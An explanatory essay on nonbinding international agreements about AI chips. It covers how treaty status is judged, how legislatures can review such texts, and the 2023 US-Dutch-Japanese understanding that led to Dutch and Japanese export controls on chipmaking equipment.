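# Nonbinding international agreements on AI and chips, and what legislatures can do about them

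## What makes an agreement binding, and why that decides who reviews it

A nonbinding instrument is a written understanding between governments that they do not intend to create obligations under international law. It may be called a memorandum of understanding (MOU), joint declaration, framework or arrangement. Since 2023, governments have made many of their promises to one another about artificial intelligence, and about the chips and data centres it runs on, in nonbinding instruments instead of treaties. A US president needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but a minister can sign a nonbinding declaration on chip supply, and in most countries the government does not have to submit it to the legislature.

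Chips are a subject of diplomacy because no country makes the advanced ones alone. Developers train and run large AI models on thousands of specialised processors working together. American companies, mainly Nvidia, design most of these processors, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the best ones. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Japanese firms supply other machines and materials, and South Korean firms supply most of the fast memory. A government that wants to keep such chips from a rival's armed forces therefore needs help from other governments. One that wants its own data centres needs the supplying countries to allow the exports.

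Governments allow or block chip exports through the export licence, which is official permission to send a controlled item to a foreign buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the list of controlled items and decides which destinations need a licence. A company that needs a licence to sell a listed chip abroad applies to the bureau and explains who will use the chip and for what. Officials approve the sale, refuse it, or approve it with conditions such as a ban on resale. The rules also cover some chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Congress gave the executive these powers in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and the executive can tighten or loosen the rules by regulation without a new vote. This delegated power makes it easy for a government to make promises about chips, because it usually already has the authority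 to issue the licences it promises.

### The test of intention

The standard definition of a treaty, in Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is a written agreement between states that is "governed by international law", whatever its title and whether it consists of one document or several. The United States never ratified the convention, but American courts and the executive accept most of it as a statement of customary international law (Mulligan 2023, *International Law and Agreements*, Congressional Research Service). International lawyers call every binding agreement between states a "treaty", while American lawyers usually keep the word for those that the Senate has approved.

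It is easy to check whether a text is in writing and whether states made it, but harder to tell whether international law governs it. The answer matters because a state that breaks a treaty is legally responsible for the breach, and the other side may claim reparation or take countermeasures. Breach of a nonbinding agreement has no such consequences. To decide whether a text is binding, most governments ask what its makers intended. Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway (2023), in *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements*, trace this test to the drafters of the Vienna Convention and also describe a rival, objective test based only on subject matter, wording and context. The two tests often lead to the same result.

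The best-known application is the International Court of Justice's 1994 judgment in *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain*, a dispute over islands, shoals and a sea boundary in the Gulf. Saudi Arabia had been mediating since 1976. In 1987 the two states accepted, in an exchange of letters, that the court should decide the matter, but they could not agree on the question to put to it. In 1990, at a summit in Doha, the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed a short document headed "Minutes". According to the minutes, Qatar now accepted Bahrain's wording of the question, and the Saudi king would go on mediating until May 1991, after which the parties could go to court. The mediation failed, and Qatar filed its case that July.

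Bahrain answered that the minutes were only a record of a negotiation. Its foreign minister told the court that he had been ready to sign a political understanding but had never thought he was committing his country to a legally binding agreement. His reason was that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty about the state's territory takes effect only after it is enacted as a law, so he had no power to sign one that would take effect at once.

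The judges held by fifteen votes to one that the minutes bound both states. They looked "above all" to the terms of the document and the circumstances of its drafting, and found that the ministers had listed commitments their governments accepted, some of them for immediate application, rather than merely summarising a discussion. The judges saw no need to consider what either minister had privately meant. Qatar's six-month delay in applying to register the minutes with the United Nations did not change their conclusion, and neither did its alleged failure to follow its own constitutional procedure for treaties.

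This precedent is uncomfortable for legislatures because the minister's signature bound Bahrain even though its constitution required a law. The word "intention" is also slightly misleading, since the court meant the intention that a reader can find in the text and its setting. In practice, this brings the test of intention close to the objective one.

A document can also look like a treaty without being one. In the International Court of Justice's *Land and Maritime Delimitation and Sovereignty over Islands (Gabon/Equatorial Guinea)* (2025), Gabon relied on a "Convention" that it said the two presidents had signed at Bata in 1974. The text had ten articles, including a cession of territory and a course for the sea boundary, and Gabon had registered it with the United Nations. The judges found that it was not a treaty. Some of its provisions appeared to make the main promises depend on later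 agreements, which were never made. The two governments held several rounds of talks about the same boundary from 1979 to 2003, and neither invoked the convention. Gabon also did not cite it in 1999 when protesting against a decree by which Equatorial Guinea claimed the islands.

Conduct after signature did not help Bahrain in 1994, but it was the main factor in the 2025 decision. The wording of the two texts probably explains the difference. The judges in the earlier case thought the Doha minutes so clear that no contrary intention could "prevail over the actual terms", whereas the Bata text supported both readings. When a text is ambiguous, what governments later do under it can settle its status years after signature.

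### How drafters signal what they mean

Careful negotiators try to leave nothing to a court. Here is an invented clause from a binding agreement on chips:

> The Parties shall approve export licences for the chips in Annex A within 60 days of application. This Agreement shall enter into force on signature.

And here is the same promise in nonbinding form:

> The Participants intend to approve export licences for the chips in Annex A within 60 days of application. This Memorandum is to come into operation on signature.

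A company planning a data centre might rely on either a binding or a nonbinding agreement, but only a binding one gives the other government a legal claim if the promised licences do not arrive.

The changes follow advice that the US State Department gives its negotiators in *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents*. For a nonbinding text, the department recommends "Participants" over "Parties", and "should", "intend to" or "expect to" over "shall", "agree" or "undertake". It discourages "entry into force", "Done at" before the place of signature, and any mention that versions in different languages are equally authentic. It also suggests that it may be useful to state expressly that the document is not legally binding.

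An agreement's title does not determine whether it is binding. The United States has entered into MOUs that it regards as binding, and the State Department warns its negotiators not to rely on the label. British officials ordinarily use "will" for a nonbinding promise, but for the State Department the word may still express a legal commitment. Bradley and colleagues recount that in the 1990s the United States considered certain defence MOUs binding, but its close allies Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom did not. In 2019 the State Department told a senator that a migration agreement with Mexico was binding, although according to a US government lawyer, Mexico considered it nonbinding.

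The International Law Commission, the United Nations body of experts that prepared the Vienna Convention, is now working on nonbinding agreements. Its drafting committee regards an express disclaimer as "normally sufficient" to identify the makers' intention, but not conclusive, according to its chair's report, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife 2026). Other provisions, such as a procedure for settling disputes, might contradict the disclaimer. Some members wanted to presume that any text with a disclaimer is nonbinding, but others feared that this would let governments make binding promises and label them nonbinding. The committee's draft, which it recommended to the full commission for provisional adoption, calls for a case-by-case assessment of all the elements together.

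Fife cited *Somalia v. Kenya* to show that calling a document a "memorandum of understanding" does not settle whether it is binding. The International Court of Justice held in that case in 2017 that a memorandum on a maritime boundary was a valid treaty, although Somalia's parliament had rejected it.

One document can also contain both binding and nonbinding promises. In a report published by the United Nations in 2025, Mathias Forteau, who leads the commission's work on the subject, cites the June 2024 security agreement between the United States and Ukraine, which is a treaty in international law but has an annex with a clause disclaiming any rights or obligations. A legislator who wants to know what the government has promised, and which promises are binding, may have to ask about each part separately.

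### Four routes for an American promise

A US president can make a commitment to a foreign government in four main ways.

| Route | Approval needed outside the executive | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | Extradition, alliances |
| Agreement authorised by Congress | Both houses, by ordinary legislation, before or after signature | Trade, military assistance |
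| Agreement by the president alone | None | Settlement of claims, recognition of governments |
| Nonbinding instrument | None | Practically any subject |

The treaty route gives legislators the most influence. The Senate can attach conditions to its consent, and the president may not ratify the treaty without accepting them. The Senate can also propose changes to the text, but these take effect only if the other countries accept them. Presidents now rarely use this route. Bill Clinton sent the Senate roughly 23 treaties a year and Barack Obama about five, according to Bradley and colleagues.

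Commentators estimate that more than nine in ten binding US agreements are executive agreements, which the president makes without the Senate's treaty vote. Congress has authorised or approved many of these by law, as it did the North American Free Trade Agreement. Others rest on an earlier treaty, as agreements about American military bases abroad often do. Without a statute or treaty, an agreement has to rest on the president's own constitutional powers, which most lawyers read narrowly. The 1973 peace agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War rested on those powers. Executive agreements of all types have also become less frequent, falling from an average of 257 a year under Clinton to 148 under Obama.

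The nonbinding route has no comparable limit on subject matter. The Constitution does not mention it, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it. The usual justification is that the president speaks for the country abroad, and that a nonbinding instrument is a joint statement of policy with another government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the State Department has cited the president's constitutional authority over diplomacy as the sole legal basis for every nonbinding instrument in its published reports from October 2023 to July 2026. One of those instruments is a multilateral understanding on the responsible military use of AI.

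The president cannot change American law through a nonbinding agreement, which does not override a statute, create a crime or release money. When the United States joined the Kimberley Process, a nonbinding scheme to keep diamonds that finance wars out of trade, Congress passed the Clean Diamond Trade Act to carry it out. The need for legislation is a check on the president, and a good reason not to regard every MOU as a disguised treaty. The check is weaker for chips than for diamonds, because Congress has already given administrations most of the power they need.

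### Form decides, not importance

Most legislatures' powers over a foreign commitment depend on its legal form. The British Parliament has 21 sitting days to object to most treaties, South Korea needs its National Assembly's consent for listed kinds of treaty, and the EU needs the European Parliament's consent for certain international agreements. None of these powers automatically covers a nonbinding text on the same subject.

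The same distinction applies within the U.S. executive branch. An agency needs the State Department's approval before it starts negotiating a binding agreement and again before it concludes one. That requirement has not applied to nonbinding agreements, so an agency could promise something to a foreign counterpart without the department's knowledge. The results can look odd, as in 2022, when the president sent an extradition treaty with Albania to the Senate, where it needed a two-thirds vote, while the understanding on military AI, arguably a weightier subject, did not need a Senate vote.

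There is a sensible case for having legislatures review binding agreements but not nonbinding ones. A treaty still binds the country after the government that made it has left office, whereas a later government can simply drop a nonbinding promise. In 1919 Secretary of State Robert Lansing used this argument to defend an understanding with Japan about China, telling senators it was a declaration of policy that would last only as long as the administration wished to continue it. Officials also make informal arrangements with foreign colleagues every day, down to the dates of meetings, and no parliament could vote on them all. Legal form also provides a fairly clear line, while people will always argue about which agreements are important.

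But the executive draws this line itself. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) uses the test of intention to decide which international agreements must be reported to Congress, and it excludes documents with only "political or moral weight". The officials who choose between "shall" and "intend to" therefore decide both whether the country has a legal obligation and whether its legislature has a say.

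### Notice, text, debate and vote

A legislature's say over an agreement can range from notice to a vote. With notice alone, it learns only that an instrument exists. If it also receives the text, members can read the conditions and annexes that a press release leaves out. A debate obliges ministers or officials to defend the commitment in public, but someone has to find time for it, and in many parliaments the government controls the timetable. Only a vote lets the legislature stop a commitment, either by refusing approval or by objecting within a fixed period.

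A legislature may have one of these without the others. In 1792 Congress authorised the postmaster general to make arrangements with foreign post offices, so it voted on agreements before their text existed. The Case Act, a 1972 reporting law that Congress extended to significant nonbinding instruments in 2022, gives it notice and the text but no vote. Timing matters as much, because members who receive the text before signature can press for changes. If they receive it a month after signature, the government has already made its promise. They can still refuse money or amend the export-control statute, if they learn of the promise in time.

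## Why governments choose nonbinding texts, and how such texts come to constrain them

Governments choose nonbinding texts because they are quick to use and easy to leave. Many harmless technical arrangements take this form, and most nonbinding promises give a legislature little reason to want a say. But some become hard to abandon once companies, budgets and other governments depend on them, even though a government can legally drop them whenever it likes. These promises work as de facto obligations, and the legislature may never have looked at them.

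### The case for a nonbinding text

Anthony Aust, a legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, wrote in *The Theory and Practice of Informal International Instruments* (1986) that governments choose informal texts because they can keep them confidential, conclude them without ceremony and amend them easily. The political scientist Charles Lipson added in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991) that governments often want to avoid a visible pledge and the ratification that goes with it, and to stay free to renegotiate when circumstances change.

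Nonbinding agreements can be much faster to conclude. A binding agreement needs two rounds of State Department approval, while a nonbinding one may take a single exchange of emails. An official at the Federal Trade Commission told Bradley and colleagues that the department says the text is fine or suggests changing "shall" to "intend to". Foreign partners may have stronger reasons to prefer nonbinding agreements. According to an official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, regulators in common-law countries such as Canada, Australia and India cannot sign a binding agreement on their own authority, and getting approval from higher up can add years.

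Nonbinding texts also suit subjects that governments do not yet understand well. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal wrote that international commitments vary in how strongly they bind governments, how precise they are, and how much authority they give to a court or other third party. Governments can relax any of these and try an arrangement before committing to it fully. An official in the Justice Department's antitrust division called nonbinding agreements "trust-building exercises", useful with countries such as China and India and perhaps a step towards a binding agreement. Hathaway's slides on the Council of Europe's website, *Nonbinding International Agreements*, suggest that the form may fit areas where technology changes quickly. A treaty that named the controlled chip models, for example, would need amending with nearly every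 new generation.

Secrecy is generally harder to defend, but it has legitimate uses. Governments planning a joint export control have reason not to announce it early, because buyers would stockpile. Bradley and colleagues also found that some of the secrecy arose because certain agencies had no policy on publishing their agreements.

In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), Kal Raustiala distinguishes whether a text is legally binding from how much it demands and whether anyone monitors compliance. A nonbinding text can be more exact and demanding than a treaty. Raustiala argues that governments that insist on a binding agreement often accept weaker content in exchange. If that is right, a legislature that required every chip agreement to be a treaty might end up voting on treaties that demand less.

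The US government defended its use of nonbinding agreements in a 2025 submission to the International Law Commission, quoted by the Congressional Research Service. It said they help "advance cooperation with minimal procedural or other requirements" where legal rights and obligations are unnecessary. The defence is stronger because a promise that needs a new law or new money must still go through Congress. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency said the budget was one reason to prefer nonbinding agreements, because the agency often has no dedicated funding for foreign projects and needs to be free to stop if Congress cuts its budget. Used this way, nonbinding agreements respect the legislature's control of spending.

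Nonbinding agreements are less credible than binding ones, so officials who badly want the other side to follow through tend to ask for a binding text. George W. Bush first proposed to Vladimir Putin a nonbinding agreement on cutting nuclear weapons, but Putin insisted on a binding one, partly to make sure that the United States was firmly committed.

### Counting the American agreements

Before Congress changed the law, even the US government had no central list of its nonbinding agreements, so Bradley and colleagues built two databases of them. For joint statements and communiqués, they searched presidential papers, State Department news releases and the department's digest of legal practice, and collected more than 800 texts. Formal agreements, which look more like treaties and often have numbered articles, were harder to find. Only 11 of the 82 agencies and offices the team examined had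 substantial collections online. The team then sent 23 freedom-of-information requests and sued three of the least responsive departments: State, Defense and Homeland Security. By May 2023 it had more than 2,400 formal agreements from 34 agencies.

Most of the content was routine. About 57 per cent of the formal agreements provided for cooperation between regulators and 53 per cent for exchanging information, and many did both. The State Department, which is responsible for American diplomacy, took part in only 252 of them, roughly a tenth of the total, compared with 540 for the Defense Department and 318 for the Energy Department.

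The drafting was often careless. The State Department advises against using "shall", but the word appeared in 45 per cent of the formal agreements and in 31 per cent of those with an express statement that they were nonbinding. Judging from the published percentages, only about two in five of the formal agreements had such a statement. Nearly a quarter referred to settling disputes, which is more common in treaties.

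The comparison covers 1989 to 2016. By the end of that period, the nonbinding agreements in the two databases were beginning to outnumber the binding agreements that the State Department had reported to Congress. The nonbinding total is certainly an undercount, since the Defense Department alone identified 6,000 documents that might fall under the team's request and had produced only several hundred. But agencies are less likely to have digitised their older records, which would make the rise look steeper than it was. Bradley and colleagues warn against relying on the trend line alone. They also interviewed agency officials, nearly all of whom reported growing use, and surveyed experts and officials abroad, all but one of whom reported the same. The rise is probably real, but nobody can say how steep it has been.

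A more serious limit for studying constraint is that the databases record what governments wrote, not what they did afterwards. A memorandum with Canada on tobacco smuggling counts as one agreement, and so does a plan to restrict a country's nuclear programme. The counts show that nonbinding agreements are common and hard to observe, but not how often one made a government do something it would rather not have done.

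The worry that presidents use nonbinding agreements to get around Congress rests on a few prominent cases. When a House committee asked John Kerry, then secretary of state, why the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was not a treaty, he answered that "you can't pass a treaty anymore". The Obama administration made both that deal and its emissions pledge in the Paris climate agreement nonbinding, which let it proceed without congressional approval. It then carried them out with powers that Congress had delegated years earlier.

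Congress did, however, pass a law that let it review the Iran deal, which showed that it could give itself a vote on a nonbinding text. Majorities in both houses voted against the deal, but under the law's terms a simple majority was not enough to stop it.

Hathaway's slides describe circumvention as a problem when officials use a nonbinding text to avoid checks inside the executive, democratic scrutiny or legal limits, or when they do not clearly tell the foreign partner that the text is nonbinding. The slides also call such texts "an important tool in the negotiator's toolkit" and suggest that transparency would ease many of the problems. The same three scholars had earlier recommended reporting reforms, and Congress adopted several of them when it amended the Case Act in 2022.

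### How a promise becomes costly to break

Suppose two governments sign a memorandum like the invented one in the previous section. The supplier "intends to approve" chip licences within 60 days, and the buyer "intends to prevent" resale to third countries. Neither would have a legal claim, but the promises could come to constrain them in at least five ways.

The most direct constraint is a benefit that one side can stop. The supplier approves licences in batches and, before each batch, checks whether the buyer has prevented resale. A buyer that breaches the agreement loses its next shipment, and the loss grows as it builds more data centres that need chips. The supplier decides for itself whether the buyer has complied, so no court has to rule. A threat can also constrain a government. In a nonbinding agreement of February 2020, the United States told the Taliban that it would withdraw its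 forces from Afghanistan by 1 May 2021, a date later moved to 31 August. President Biden said afterwards that missing the August deadline would probably have led to attacks on American troops, a harsher penalty than most treaties carry.

An executive can turn a promise to a foreign government into domestic law by using regulatory powers that the legislature has already delegated. For example, it tells the foreign government how it will use its discretion over export licences, and an agency issues a matching rule. Companies must obey the rule or face a penalty, even though the promise itself is not legally binding. A later government can repeal the rule, but it has to issue a new one to do so and deal with the companies that planned around the old one.

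The Basel Accords on banking are nonbinding internationally, but national regulators have based binding rules for banks on them. Under the Iran deal, which the United States regarded as nonbinding, Washington waived American sanctions. A United Nations Security Council resolution also incorporated the deal and ended the international sanctions, which made the deal part of a text with legal effect.

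Money tends to commit a government gradually. In 1997 the US Defense Department pledged $10 million over four years to help Russia's atomic energy ministry modify reactors that produced plutonium. Amendments raised the sum to $51 million in 1998 and $80.8 million in 2000. After each increase, stopping would have wasted more of the department's earlier spending. But a legislature also has the most power over spending, because it can refuse the next appropriation. Some agencies set their own limits. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration's legal guidance requires a binding agreement for any transfer of money or staff. Private investment has no equivalent check. A company that builds a factory because of a memorandum will press its government to honour the memorandum, even if no legislator has read it.

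A standing working group breaks one large promise into many small ones. Officials agree on tasks for the next meeting and have to explain any they haven't done. Richard Baxter, a scholar of international law, thought that bureaucrats keep such promises by "force of bureaucratic habit". The texts also multiply. The Federal Aviation Administration often signs a general memorandum, then adds an annex for a research programme, such as one on de-icing aircraft, and an appendix to the annex stating what each side will spend. A legislator who obtained only the memorandum would miss the spending terms. Working groups can also become permanent institutions. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe grew out of the nonbinding Helsinki Accords of 1975 and still rests on nonbinding agreements.

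Reciprocity and reputation can constrain governments without formal enforcement. If one regulator stops sharing information, the other can stop too, and this is often enough to keep both sharing. Reciprocity works less well when one side has to act first, for example by paying a large sum before the other starts work. If a government breaks its word on chips, its reputation may suffer and others may trust it less on tariffs or defence, though how much less is very hard to measure. Governments often think that breaking a nonbinding promise harms their reputation less than breaking a treaty, which is one reason they choose nonbinding texts.

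Conditional benefits and regulations are probably the most powerful of these mechanisms, because a breach would harm an identifiable party. The buyer would lose its chips, or a company would face a changed rule. Reputational effects are the easiest to assert but the hardest to demonstrate.

### When governments walk away

This would matter much less if governments regularly dropped nonbinding promises with few consequences, and there is evidence that they can. In May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the Iran deal, and his administration brought back the sanctions without asking Congress. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, but it had to base its case on a 1955 treaty of friendship because the deal gave it no claim that the United States would recognise.

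After the exit, Iran began exceeding the deal's limits on uranium enrichment in 2019, roughly as reciprocity would predict. But much of the immediate harm fell on Iran and on European companies that had returned to the country after the sanctions were lifted. The sanctions waivers had constrained those who relied on them more than the government that issued them, and other de facto obligations can be lopsided in the same way.

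Compliance by itself is weak evidence that a nonbinding text constrains governments, since they often promise what they were going to do anyway. In the early twentieth century the Roosevelt administration made an arrangement about jurisdiction in the cities at either end of the Panama Canal. William Howard Taft, who defended it as secretary of war, called it "revocable at will", yet later administrations kept to it. They may have felt committed or just found it convenient. Cases where a government wanted to leave but stayed, renegotiated or gave something up to get out are more informative.

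Governments do not always keep treaties either. International law has few formal means of enforcement, and states follow treaties, as they do nonbinding promises, from some mixture of self-interest, reciprocity and concern for their reputation. Bradley and colleagues think treaties are still usually harder to abandon, in part because an open legislative debate shows the foreign partner how much domestic support an agreement has, a signal the government gives up if it avoids its legislature.

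### Estoppel, good faith and interpretation

It is more disputed whether a nonbinding text can have legal effects as well as the practical ones described so far. The boldest claim is based on estoppel, the principle that a state may not go back on a clear statement if another state has relied on it and would suffer from the reversal. In the case of the invented memorandum, the buyer could argue that it spent billions on data centres because the supplier had promised licences, so the supplier may no longer refuse them. Some scholars accept this reasoning, but Bradley and colleagues, citing guidelines by the legal committee of the Organization of American States, answer that state practice has not established it. The supplier could also reply that the buyer signed a text disclaiming legal obligation, so it can hardly say that it was misled about the risk.

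Good faith raises a similar difficulty. Few people would object to a duty to negotiate honestly, but if good faith also required governments to do what they had said they intended to do, a memorandum would differ little from a treaty. In *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, Santalova (2026), an assistant to the Russian member of the International Law Commission, reports that members were cautious about both doctrines at the 2026 session.

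The use of nonbinding texts to interpret treaties is better established. When a treaty is unclear, a later nonbinding statement by its parties can be evidence of what they take it to mean. Investment tribunals sometimes use nonbinding instruments to fill gaps in binding agreements. Nonbinding texts can also contribute to customary law or prepare the way for a treaty, as two declarations on the Baltic Sea did for a 1992 convention on its marine environment. In these cases the legal force comes from the treaty or custom, not the nonbinding text.

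It is less clear whether later conduct could turn a nonbinding agreement into a binding one. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the commission, doubted it in *Statement on the Second and Third Reports on Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (2026). He thought that governments might take on an obligation through their conduct, but that this could be a new obligation, separate from the original text. One of his concerns was that if a text could become binding by degrees, an executive could use it to avoid the congressional approval that some countries require for treaties. He told his colleagues that he had once argued for agreements with no legal effects, but had come to see that they can have some. He proposed stating the possible indirect effects in general terms and not borrowing rules on amendment or termination from treaty law.

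In 2003 the US Supreme Court held that the foreign policy behind a binding executive agreement displaced a California insurance law. Bradley and colleagues think a court could conceivably extend this reasoning to a nonbinding agreement, but this remains speculative because no court has done so.

### Work at the United Nations, in the Americas and in Europe

Three international bodies have worked on these problems. The legal committee of the Organization of American States began a study in 2016, with the American law professor Duncan Hollis as rapporteur, and issued guidelines on binding and nonbinding agreements in 2020. The guidelines draw on the practice of thirteen countries. One finding is that governments "currently suffer from an information deficit" and often do not know how many political commitments they have made or what is in them.

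In March 2021, the Council of Europe's committee of government legal advisers held a workshop whose concept note listed advantages of nonbinding agreements but warned that their use was "not without dangers". Germany's legal adviser said at the meeting that his government now used joint declarations of intent where it would once have concluded a treaty. The committee sent governments a questionnaire in March 2022, and their replies have been public since December 2024 (Forteau 2025, *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*).

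The International Law Commission's project has the widest reach but is still at an early stage. The commission added the topic to its programme in 2023. A funding crisis at the United Nations shortened its 2025 session, leaving members no time to debate Forteau's second report properly. They considered it in May 2026, together with a third report. On 5 June the full commission provisionally adopted the five draft conclusions recommended by its drafting committee, according to the commission's *Daily Bulletin* (2026).

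The draft defines a nonbinding agreement as one that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. Fife, who chaired the drafting committee, explained that "as such" leaves room for other legal consequences, which the commission will consider at later sessions. Under another conclusion, the draft does not affect the procedures states follow in drafting and adopting these texts. It therefore neither helps nor hinders a parliament that wants a vote on nonbinding agreements.

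Santalova expects Forteau to take up the harder remaining parts in 2027, proposing a list of signs that a text is or is not binding, for use when the text does not specify, and conclusions on legal effects. Oyarzábal complained that the work was moving too slowly and wanted the list in 2026. He would also have preferred guidelines for officials who draft these texts, since careful drafting can prevent many disputes. Other members feared that too much regulation would deprive governments of the flexibility that makes the form useful. Governments had a chance to comment on the commission's work when the General Assembly's legal committee debated it. The Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026) dates that debate to 26–28 October 2026.

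## The 2023 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan on chipmaking machines

In late January 2023, American, Dutch and Japanese officials met in Washington and, according to press reports, agreed to limit sales of chipmaking machines to China. None of the three governments published a text. By 1 September, the Netherlands and Japan both required export licences for a range of these machines. Ministers imposed the requirements under delegated powers, so neither parliament voted on them.

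### Why the United States needed partners

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips and of the American technology for making them. In a letter to the lower house that December (Tweede Kamer, *Wapenexportbeleid*, 2022), the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, wrote that American companies could in principle no longer ship these products to China, and that American citizens and residents had to stop working on advanced chip production there. The rules affected Dutch companies only indirectly, she added, through their American subsidiaries and staff.

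That left a gap, because much of the equipment in a chip factory is not American. A lithography machine shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and chipmakers repeat the step dozens of times to build a processor. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area and generally reduce the power needed per calculation, so the best AI chips depend on the most advanced machines. ASML's most advanced model uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer, can still make advanced chips if the factory exposes each layer several times.

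The United States, Japan and the Netherlands together held about 70 per cent of the market for chipmaking equipment, according to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、米日オランダ合意 中国包囲網の「一里塚」* (2023). If the United States had acted alone, Dutch and Japanese competitors could have filled many of the Chinese orders that American manufacturers would have lost.

### Talks without a published text

Dutch members of parliament knew about the talks before they ended. At the Tweede Kamer's question time (*Vragenuur*) on 22 November 2022, Koekkoek of the pro-European party Volt asked how strong the Dutch position was in the three-way talks, and whether the country should negotiate through the EU instead. Schreinemacher answered that export control was a national power. She feared that pooling Dutch interests with those of other EU members might lead to DUV technology being given away to the Americans in the negotiations.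 She described any new restriction as a Dutch decision about Dutch security, not a step towards the United States. Hammelburg, of the liberal party D66, complained of having to read the minister's position in vague terms in a newspaper, when it should have come in a letter to the house.

A committee asked for that letter the next day. Schreinemacher sent it on 1 December with a confidential annex that only members could read, and officials gave closed briefings that month. She would not disclose what the other governments wanted.

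On 12 December the newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* reported a deal. Hammelburg and a D66 colleague, Sjoerdsma, asked whether the cabinet had agreed to restrictions, what exactly it had agreed and why it had not told the house. The ministers replied on 20 December that the talks were confidential and that no change of policy was at issue "at this moment", according to the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022), the official record of written answers. Schreinemacher announced a change of policy eleven weeks later.

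The decisive meeting seems to have been on 27 January 2023. According to Jiji Press' *半導体規制、米日オランダ合意 中国包囲網で協力* (2023), White House spokesman John Kirby confirmed that officials had been talking for several days but would not give the result. He left it to Japan and the Netherlands to describe the talks. Bloomberg reported an agreement the same day. The *Financial Times*, as cited by Jiji Press, reported that the governments were keeping the agreement quiet because they feared Chinese retaliation.

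Japan was no more forthcoming. *Japan may opt for milder chip-equipment curbs on China than U.S.* (Takenaka and Kelly, 2023) reports that a senior member of the ruling party told Reuters on 8 February that Tokyo might choose milder restrictions than Washington's. Six days later, when a journalist asked about the reported deal, the trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, answered that Japan "has not made decisions on any policy" to tighten controls on these exports, according to a transcript from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (METI, 2023).

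The evidence for an understanding is therefore the press reports and what the two governments did next. It is fairly strong evidence that they agreed on something, but it does not show what the terms were. Nobody outside the governments knows whether the officials wrote anything down, let alone whether they wrote "shall" or "intend to", so outsiders cannot apply the test of intention.

### The Dutch regulation

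Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measure in a letter of 8 March 2023, printed in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She named the most advanced DUV immersion lithography and certain deposition machines, which lay down thin layers of material on a wafer. She did not mention China or any agreement, but she wrote that the Netherlands had held talks with "international partners", and that these talks had also shown the need for extra national controls.

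She also explained why the government was not using the normal international route. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a nonbinding forum in which 42 countries agree on lists of sensitive goods, which the EU automatically copies into its binding Dual-Use Regulation. But the forum decides by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block a proposal. The Netherlands would still submit one, though she thought it had little chance. Meanwhile she would use a clause of the Dual-Use Regulation that lets a member state control further items on grounds of public security. A Dutch decree had already given the minister that power.

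Schreinemacher signed the regulation, the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), on 23 June. The Staatscourant, the government gazette, published it on 30 June, and it took effect on 1 September. It requires a licence to export six kinds of equipment from the Netherlands to any country outside the EU, along with related software, technology and specially designed parts. The explanatory note refers to advanced weapons and the security of "allies", but not to China or the Washington talks. Schreinemacher's ministry expected 24 licence applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

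The lithography entry shows how much a technical annex can decide. It covers every scanner that uses light with a wavelength below 193 nanometres. It also covers scanners at or above that wavelength if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less and align a new pattern with the one beneath it to within 1.50 nanometres. The feature size comes from a standard formula:

> smallest feature = K × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

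The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and K is a constant that the rule-maker chooses. ASML's immersion machines use 193-nanometre light and have a numerical aperture of 1.35. The Wassenaar list set K at 0.35, which gave about 50 nanometres, so these machines were not controlled. The Dutch regulation sets K at 0.25, which gives about 36 nanometres, so the newer machines, which also meet the alignment limit, need a licence.

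### The Japanese ordinance

On 31 March 2023 Nishimura's ministry published a draft ordinance adding 23 kinds of equipment to Japan's control list and invited public comment. It issued the final version on 23 May, and the controls took effect on 23 July. The ministry's summary, METI (2023), lists three items for cleaning wafers, eleven for deposition, one for heat treatment, four for lithography, three for etching and one for inspection. The legal basis is the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act, which already required the minister's permission for listed exports.

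The summary does not mention China or the understanding. It lists the aims as preventing military use and complementing Wassenaar, and notes that the ministry had considered the latest controls in "related countries". The licence requirement applies to every destination, but exports to 42 countries and territories qualify for bulk licences, which cover many shipments. Exports to the other 160 or so, including China, need individual approval.

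Asked whether the measure was aimed at China, Nishimura said it was not aimed at any particular country. He said he had exchanged views with allies, including the Americans and the Dutch, but that Japan was neither following the American rules of October 2022 nor aligning itself with them. CISTEC, a Japanese body that advises companies on trade controls, reports these remarks in *半導体製造装置 23品目の貨物等省令追加に関する省令改正案の概要* (2023).

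The Dutch and Japanese lists suggest closer coordination than either minister described. Five of the six kinds of equipment in the Dutch regulation have a close counterpart in CISTEC's short descriptions of the Japanese items. A pellicle, which appears in the first two rows of the table, is a thin film that keeps dust off a lithography mask.

| Dutch regulation | Closest Japanese item |
|---|---|
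| EUV pellicles | Protective covers for EUV masks |
| Equipment for making EUV pellicles | Equipment for making those covers |
| Advanced lithography scanners | Immersion lithography machines |
| Atomic-layer deposition of certain metals | No close match |
| Equipment for growing crystalline silicon layers | Equipment for growing ordered layers of silicon or silicon compounds |
| Plasma deposition of insulation without voids | Plasma deposition of insulation without gaps |

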